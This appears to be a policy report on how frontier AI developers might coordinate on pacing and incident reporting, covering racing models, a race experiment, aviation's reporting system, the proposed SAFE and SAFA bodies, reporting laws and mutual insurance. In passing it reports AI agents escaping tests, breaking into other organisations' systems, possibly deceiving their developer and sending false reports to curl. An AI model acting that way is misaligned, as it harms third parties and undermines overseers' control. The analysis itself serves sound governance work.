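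Between the cutoffs, both companies would rather pace. But if a company's rival races regardless, slowing to half speed would lose the company 20 points of growth, which outweighs the danger it would avoid. So each company does what it expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead slows down while its rival catches up, then starts racing again. It earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced all along, a small loss but enough to make a profit-maximising company race.

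When the danger exceeds the upper cutoff, racing is no longer stable. A leading company then earns more profit by slowing down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing.

Pacing is hardest on the leader, which gives up its advantage by waiting while the company behind races until it catches up. Only the leader waits because, in the model, the danger depends only on the more capable company, so a pause by the other would not reduce it. By this logic, Anthropic's decision not to pause without a significant lead makes some sense. But outside the model, a company in second place can cause harm too, for example if its agents break into other companies' systems.

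Companies can sustain pacing more easily when safety progresses faster, when the danger is greater, or when they are more patient. Each company can also threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when danger is moderate, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both companies prefer pacing to racing.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

A company can respond to a rival's racing only after noticing it. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so competitors may not learn about an advance until months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay of $L$ between developing a model and releasing it, and assume that a model brings neither profit nor danger until its release. A company that secretly races for a period of $L$ builds a lead of $(1-g)L$, which it keeps even if its rival then races too.

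The paper's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing still holds. The figures below use the example's rates and assume that companies discount future profits by 30 percent a year.

| Yearly danger above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 11 percent | About 6 months |
| 12 percent | About 13 months |
| 15 percent | About 3 years |
| Above 20 percent | Any delay |

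Near the lower cutoff, companies gain little from pacing, so even a short period of secrecy can make cheating worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, they pace because they fear the disaster itself, so secrecy doesn't matter.

Companies can therefore benefit from letting someone reveal their internal progress, as long as their rivals do the same. The assumption that unreleased models are harmless looks doubtful after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from inside a test. If internal models are dangerous too, racing in secret already carries a risk, which would make it somewhat less attractive.

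Agreement is easier in the model than it would be in practice. Both companies know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it, whereas real developers disagree about both. There are also more than two real developers, and one that thinks the danger is exaggerated would race when the others wanted to pace. But the companies in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies considered that harm.

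### How people behaved in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for small sums of money. They recruited participants online and analysed 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

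Each round also paid a small amount, always more for an unsafe choice. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The table shows the points a player could expect from a nine-round race (the average length under these rules) and how often participants chose unsafe development from the second round on.

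| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against a player who is always safe | Observed share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64 percent |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56 percent |

When the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, two players who always chose safely would have done far better than two who never did. But a player could beat an opponent who always chose safely by making a single unsafe choice, which added little risk. This probably explains much of the unsafe play, though an unsafe choice would have gained the player less if the opponent retaliated.

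Fernández Domingos and Han found practically no difference in how safely people played at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, although they had predicted safer play at 90 percent. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either. A group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

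An opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. At that ratio, a player who would choose it half the time after a safe choice would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one. When the analysis also let the effects of earlier choices and race position depend on one another, an opponent's unsafe choice still made the odds 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for players whose own last choice was safe.

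The effect looks weaker in another of the paper's analyses, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds of a player also choosing unsafely by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from differences between pairs. The researchers had not planned to analyze how players responded to one another, and they warn against treating the link as causal.

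The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest analyses, each step that a player fell further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent when both players had just chosen safely. In the other, the increase was about 27 percent and could easily have been due to chance. In simpler analyses, players who were ahead took slightly more risks.

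The experiment offers some support for the worry that one company's carelessness spreads to others, but little for the idea that the company in last place is the most dangerous. It did not test whether players would endanger other people, the harm that matters most for shared norms, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The players also had no customers or regulators to answer to, and company executives may respond differently when the stakes are much higher than £2.

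### Responsible Care and norms without penalties

The chemical industry offers evidence from real companies over many years. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Four years later the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution and safety. For more than a decade the programme had no compulsory outside inspections, and members that ignored the codes faced no serious penalty.

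King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the Responsible Care programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside it. They concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit penalties, because members can free-ride by benefiting from the programme's good name without meeting its requirements.

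Later research was more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that plants whose owners took part in the programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside it. But a separate study by the same economists, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that the programme reduced accidents.

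One explanation is that an accident injures a company's workers, destroys its equipment and leads to lawsuits, whereas pollution mostly harms people who can't easily trace it to one plant. Companies may have used the programme's safety advice because it saved them money, but ignored the parts of the programme that mainly benefited others. If AI developers behave similarly, their norms will hold best for tests that protect their own customers, and worst for precautions that protect volunteers, bystanders or public trust.

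The comparison is imperfect. Companies joined the trade association for many reasons, and researchers can only partly adjust for the differences between members and other companies. Chemical plants also had to report their toxic emissions to the government, which allowed researchers to identify members that fell short. AI developers publish no data as easy to compare, so a similar failure might go unnoticed for longer. The trade association later required outside certification, evidently because its members' word was no longer enough.

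### The calls to slow down in 2026

By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that, under the conditions they attached, several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company committed to moving first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

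These positions resemble the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each company would pace if it expected the others to. If the companies mean what they say, they need reassurance that the others will pace more than they need convincing that AI is dangerous. But a company that preferred to race could safely make the same offer, because it wouldn't have to act on it as long as one important competitor refused.

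In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

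Critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. The model partly supports them, because pacing makes both companies richer between the two cutoffs. Pacing may still be a good idea, since those profits come from avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone. But a company's enthusiasm for pacing is poor evidence of public spirit, and governments should check whether the terms also shut out newcomers.

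Companies have shown some restraint without an agreement. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws that attackers could have misused it. The Future of Life Institute reports that a successor with added safeguards, Fable 5, reached the public in June. Anthropic gave up some sales in the meantime, but it held back only the release, not its research, so it risked less of its lead than it would have by pausing development. A public release followed by a wave of cyberattacks would also have been very bad for the company itself.

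Anthropic also committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and follow its unreleased models. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Such evaluators could shorten the delay that makes secret racing attractive, but only if they are allowed to tell competitors, or someone competitors trust, when a company speeds up. Musk's support for pacing didn't include a similar pledge for xAI, where the index's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

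## Can clubs, laws or insurance stop free-riding among AI developers?

To stop free-riding, an arrangement has to make reporting less burdensome for companies or silence more harmful to them. To judge whether it will, it helps to ask what burden a report places on the company that files it, what a company loses by staying silent, who could find out that it had, and who funds the system. Several 2026 proposals borrow from aviation, where the answers are unusually favorable.

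### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

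The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over licences, took over collecting and analysing the reports. The FAA still funds the programme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report safety problems to NASA. NASA's analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA without revealing who reported it. Many of the anonymised reports go into a public database.

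Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar records. It can then put the violation on file, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone who has broken the rules in the previous five years.

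NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. These numbers don't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary.

Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $10,000 and the FAA has a one-in-twenty chance of noticing a mistake. Filing a report saves the pilot an expected $500 for perhaps half an hour's work. Only the person who files gets this protection, so a pilot can't free-ride on a colleague's report. The chance of discovery is also fairly high, because controllers watch the aircraft and the other pilot saw what happened and may file too.

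The FAA controls much of the punishment that a pilot fears, so it can promise to waive that punishment. But an AI developer that reports an incident fears plaintiffs, customers and investors as well as regulators, and no single agency can make that promise for all of them. A legislature could stop plaintiffs from using the reports in court, but that might leave injured people without the evidence they need.

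Anonymity also protects a pilot better than an AI company, because there are hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots but only a handful of companies that build the most advanced models. A report of agents escaping from a test through an unknown software flaw would have pointed to OpenAI even without its name. Pilots also share the danger because they are on board when something goes wrong, while most of the harm from an AI incident may fall on strangers.

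An engineer at an AI company is more like a pilot than the company is. A neutral body could take engineers' reports directly and publish the lessons. But engineers mainly fear being fired by their employer, so a regulator's promise would achieve little unless the law also stopped employers from firing them for reporting.

NASA's role matters as much as the immunity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine case studies in safety-critical industries and considers, among other differences, whether a regulator or another government agency runs the system.

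### The SAFE exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Most of these companies sell chips, security or software to organisations that use AI, so they would benefit from knowing how other companies' agents fail.

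Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also have to report certain near misses and preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions and a record of the tools it used. Intent is irrelevant under the draft. According to Axios, a company would have to report an incident even if it had believed its test was a simulation. The rule would therefore cover the break-ins during Anthropic's and Google's tests.

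Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of customer data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would also have four business days to file a confidential report, 30 days to release a public one, and 90 days to report on their repairs.

Under these deadlines, Google's public report would have been due around the end of August 2026, almost three weeks before the Wall Street Journal exposed the break-ins. If the deadline for the Medicare breach ran from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented it, OpenAI would have had to tell the exchange by 18 August, more than three weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But public reports are subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company that wanted more time could probably find one that applied.

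The table compares the exchange with its model in aviation.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| What does a report cost? | Little time, and some protection from punishment in return | Staff time, possible embarrassment and a written record that plaintiffs may demand |
| What does a silent party lose? | The chance to have a penalty waived | Nothing certain, because the exchange would focus on learning, not enforcement |
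| Who could detect silence? | Controllers, colleagues and anyone with the flight data | The organisation that an agent entered, if it notices |
| Who pays for upkeep? | The FAA | The announcement names no funder |

SAFE would have no formal safe harbour. The alliance is relying on cybersecurity companies' habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But security companies mostly share information about attackers, while SAFE would ask members to describe how their own agents attacked others, which is more damaging to admit.

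The drafters' comparison with aviation mixes two systems. NASA's system relies on people's own accounts, while flight recorders mainly serve official accident investigations, which airlines can't opt out of. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent could act as its flight recorder. SAFE combines this kind of preserved evidence with voluntary membership. The evidence would help analysts find the cause of a failure, but without legal protection it would also help plaintiffs, which gives cautious companies a reason not to join.

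SAFE could fill a gap in the sharing of near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the existing system for software flaws works poorly for agents, because there may be no patch to issue when an agent uses access it shouldn't have had. He expects the most value from cases in which an agent probes a boundary and fails, because nobody publishes those.

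The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) recommends neutral governance, in which no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as non-voting observers. This arrangement should reassure smaller members, but a company that fears an investigation may still hesitate to describe a break-in to an exchange that officials attend.

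Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published its draft SAFE guidelines. Amazon joined that day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, which also lists Microsoft and Mistral among the members contributing tools. Joining does not commit members to reporting, because SAFE was still a draft open for comment in early September, according to the alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open*.

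Without the three leading developers, SAFE could still learn a lot from companies such as Visa and Capital One, which run agents on a large scale and may see failures that the developers never hear about. But SAFE would miss most break-ins during developers' own tests, the incidents that prompted the proposal.

### SAFA and the problem of who has to join

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a separate organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

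SAFE would mainly collect reports, while SAFA would set rules. According to Li Jia (李佳) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, set standards for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

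Two of these functions could reduce free-riding directly. Defining precisely what a promise requires would make it easier to show that a company had broken it. Certified auditors could find withheld incidents if companies gave them access to internal logs.

The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms. The brokerage industry also regulates itself, but US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that dislikes the rules can't simply leave and keep trading. FINRA charges its members fees and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

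An AI developer could leave the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) or never join. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have. SAFA might gain some enforcement power if governments bought only from certified developers, or if insurers charged uncertified ones more. Otherwise, its standards would mainly bind the companies that already wanted them.

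Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a body backed by the US government in July. Li reports that the White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

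Meta argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products and that no public or private body should govern them all, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang calls AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve. Their view is more convincing for harms to a company's own customers than for harms to shared resources, because the company seldom pays for the latter.

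Critics also fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, which anyone can download. SAFA would decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. Li reports that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round, but that SAFA's standards could later apply to them if their models became capable enough. They could then face rules written by their largest competitors. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of sales for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 10 percent for one with $50 million.

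The founders could reduce this problem by linking fees to revenue and giving smaller developers seats on the board. In September they had not settled the membership rules and were still discussing who might run the organisation. No launch has been confirmed since. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would help, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public concern.

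### The White House accord and antitrust law

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and use, make an internal team responsible for those controls, have an outside party assess them, and appoint a board committee to receive the internal and external findings.

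None of these commitments requires a company to tell other developers about an incident. The opinion newsletter *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word accord contains no deadlines, named auditors or consequences for breaking it. Meta's signature is consistent with its objection to SAFA, since the accord makes each company responsible for its own technology.

The companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which may matter more than the commitments because it could help protect them from antitrust claims. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver before companies could discuss slowing down together. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to reduce the quality of their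 products and slow their improvement.

The Center for AI Safety suggests that the sentence about meetings could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic, because a presidential accord may signal that federal officials won't object, but it doesn't change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses. Some federal officials may also object. The Federal Trade Commission is one of the two main federal enforcers of antitrust law, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has called the companies' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors, according to *Incumbent Advantage*.

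Antitrust law is a better reason for caution about coordinated pauses than about sharing incidents. An agreement to slow development resembles an agreement to produce less, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A description of a badly configured test, by contrast, contains no prices or release plans. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

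The usual remedy for free-riding is for a club to withhold its information from companies that don't contribute, but a group of market leaders that excludes a small competitor may look like a cartel. A club would be less likely to look like one if it admitted anyone who agreed to report on the same terms, as MITRE's exchange broadly does. It would then exclude only companies that had chosen not to contribute.

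### What the law requires developers to report

Some governments have replaced the choice to report with a duty. The table compares the main rules for developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | What triggers a report? | First deadline | Who receives it? | Maximum penalty | What do other developers see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No routine publication |
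| EU code of practice | The same incidents | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same authorities | None of its own, but following the code helps to show compliance with the Act | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation | Anonymised, combined information in annual reports from 2027 |
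| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Annual reports from that office |

In Congress, H.R. 9333 would rely on voluntary reporting, so it would not penalise a developer for staying silent.

In the example of five developers, a developer gained 2 by withholding a report. A fine would deter this only if it exceeded 2 divided by the chance of discovery, so it would have to exceed 8 if others discovered one in four withheld incidents, and 40 if they discovered one in twenty. The EU's penalty is by far the strongest deterrent. A company with yearly sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU but at most $1 million for one violation in California, which may well be less than it would spend on lawyers after a serious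 incident.

The threat of a large fine achieves little if the law doesn't cover the incident. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) check against the Hugging Face breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories, and the breach didn't meet the three that require actual harm, such as bodily injury, or catastrophic damage, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in losses.

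The fourth category is deception of the developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's models may have used deception, although the models may simply have used every available means to solve their task. Any deception arguably happened outside such a test, because the test was meant to elicit hacking in a closed environment and not an attack on a real company. The increased risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

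A developer therefore has to judge whether an event points to a future catastrophe before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need the report first to make that judgement. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or that reveal a failure of safety measures. All the 2026 break-ins would probably have met at least one of these tests.

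Even a reported incident may teach competitors little. The state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, and combined figures in an annual report won't show an engineer which setting to check. Some state laws also restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena complain that such findings would be far less useful if they stayed in a state agency in Illinois. The EU can share information with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements, but those governments would still have to pass the lessons on to developers.

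### Do mandates produce thin reports or drive out voluntary ones?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less information voluntarily if sharing it can trigger a legal duty. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, raised a related concern that rigidly requiring developers to give the government information and access to their models could lead them to limit their cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*.

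Aviation is some evidence against the Forum's warning. American airlines must report accidents to investigators, yet pilots still send NASA about 100,000 voluntary reports a year. The two systems cover mostly different events, and the voluntary one offers protection from punishment. An AI law could copy this division by requiring companies to report break-ins and injuries quickly, while barring regulators from using a company's voluntary reports of near misses as evidence against it. The warning applies mainly to systems without such a barrier.

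Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that withhold it. Requiring all companies to disclose would reduce this disadvantage, but only if the requirement were enforced, because a company that ignored it undetected would look even better next to competitors that complied.

Thin reports are a fair concern, but they depend on how legislators write the mandate. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could first send a simple notice, then a thorough report once they resolve the incident or officials ask for one. They also want agencies to have the power to specify what reports must contain and to investigate when a report leaves questions unanswered. A company could still send a vague first notice under these rules, but it would have to expect follow-up questions.

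A more serious problem is that companies can avoid a reporting duty by not looking for incidents. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a developer's old logs contain a break-in. Searching them costs 1, and reporting a break-in costs 10. If the developer doesn't search, there is a 10 percent chance that someone else will expose a break-in, which would cost it 20. The expected cost is 4 if the developer searches and 2 if it doesn't, so it doesn't search.

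The law could change this by treating companies more leniently when they report problems they found themselves. If that cut the cost of reporting from 10 to 3, searching would have an expected cost of 1.9 and become the cheaper choice. Alternatively, the law could require regular searches. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company that has to report only what a risk assessment reveals will be tempted to assess less carefully, unless the law sets a minimum standard. They also favour periodic reports that combine and anonymise less urgent findings, so that a company isn't punished for discovering a problem.

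### Singapore's pilot

Lawrence Wong's proposal of 28 October 2026 would reduce governments' reliance on developers for safety information. He pointed out that this information comes mainly from the companies that make advanced models, although governments and businesses also encounter serious failures when they use them. The countries in his proposed pilot would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, according to The Straits Times.

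User reports could expose incidents that a developer had withheld. If a hospital in one country and a bank in another described the same failure, investigators would know that it affected more than one customer. The developer would then gain less from staying silent, even if it never joined the pilot. But users could not report most break-ins during a developer's internal tests, and they would often not know why a model had failed.

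Governments might also free-ride. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* quotes Wong as saying that participation can remain voluntary and that countries can contribute according to their interests and capabilities. A country could therefore read other countries' reports without reporting failures in its own ministries. The Australian government's delay in announcing the Medicare breach suggests that governments, too, want to avoid embarrassment.

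At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, Wong proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing AI incident reports across borders. The hosts, Finland and Norway, said expert talks would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Wong said the pilot's small scale was an advantage because participants could test what works before building anything larger. Nobody has yet settled who would pay for the exchange or whether developers would see the reports it collected.

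### Can insurers make companies watch one another?

An insurer has its own reason to learn about failures, because it pays for them. It can require a customer to report incidents promptly and refuse a claim if the customer hid something. It can also inspect the customer's safety work and charge more if it is poor. Premiums pay for the inspections, so the insurer doesn't need donors.

Insurance can also make companies more careless. Suppose an accident at an AI developer costs outsiders 100. Taking care costs the developer 3 a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 10 to 4 percent, which reduces the expected damage by 6 a year. A developer that must pay for all the damage takes care. If an insurer pays instead and charges everyone the same premium, the developer saves nothing by being careful, so it stops taking care.

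A mutual insurer, such as the one that American nuclear operators own, gives its members a reason to monitor each other. If five developers share every claim equally, a member that takes care saves itself only 1.2, which is still too little to justify spending 3. But its carelessness costs the other four a total of 4.8 a year. Suppose inspections cost each member 1 and let the mutual charge a careless member 6 more. Each member then takes care, and its total cost falls from 10 to 8, made up of 4 for claims, 3 for care and 1 for inspections.

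American nuclear law creates a similar connection between companies. Each reactor owner has insurance cover of about $500 million. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the reactor owners have to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. One operator's carelessness can therefore cost all the others money, in addition to the reputational damage that led them to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

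Trout thinks insurance could make advanced AI safer, but he expects that governments would have to intervene for that to happen. One option he discusses is compulsory insurance for catastrophes, designed to encourage a mutual or another specialised insurer. Companies could not use an insurer that they own and that covers only them, because no other company would then share the losses or have a reason to inspect them.

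Compulsory insurance matters because the companies that most need inspection may be the least willing to buy cover. A developer that owns only 40 can't lose more than 40, so taking care saves it an expected 2.4, which is less than the 3 that care costs. It has little reason to buy insurance that would mostly protect outsiders. A very rich company might also stay out, since it can pay for its own accidents. If both stayed out of the mutual, its members would have no way to influence the companies most likely to cause an accident or most able to pay for one.

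A mutual would also struggle with damage larger than its funds. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders 10,000 but the members could pay only 500. A precaution that cost 100 and lowered the chance of the accident by 6 percentage points would be worth 600 to society but only 30 to the mutual, so the members would reject it. Governments would therefore need safety rules for the worst catastrophes even if every developer had insurance.

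AI companies may have accidents at the same time, which is a problem for a mutual insurer, since it depends on most members avoiding accidents in any one year. Anthropic, Meta and Google all used Irregular's tests, so a mutual could have faced three claims from one contractor's mistakes. It would also have had a strong reason to warn every member as soon as the first one reported the problem, and it could have required them all to check their connections.

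The members of an AI insurance mutual would be competitors, unlike most nuclear operators of the time. They might worry that inspectors would leak their technical secrets, or that other members would vote to raise their premiums in order to take their customers. An independent inspection staff would help with both worries. The mutual could still keep its findings from non-members, and its owners would all want to keep embarrassing findings from plaintiffs. A law that made insurance compulsory could also require the mutual to publish anonymised lessons.

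Insurers can't price harm that never leads to a claim, and harm to shared resources seldom does. Developers who formed a mutual insurer would have a financial reason to prevent the next break-in at a bank, but hardly any to stop their models from sending false reports to the open-source project curl.
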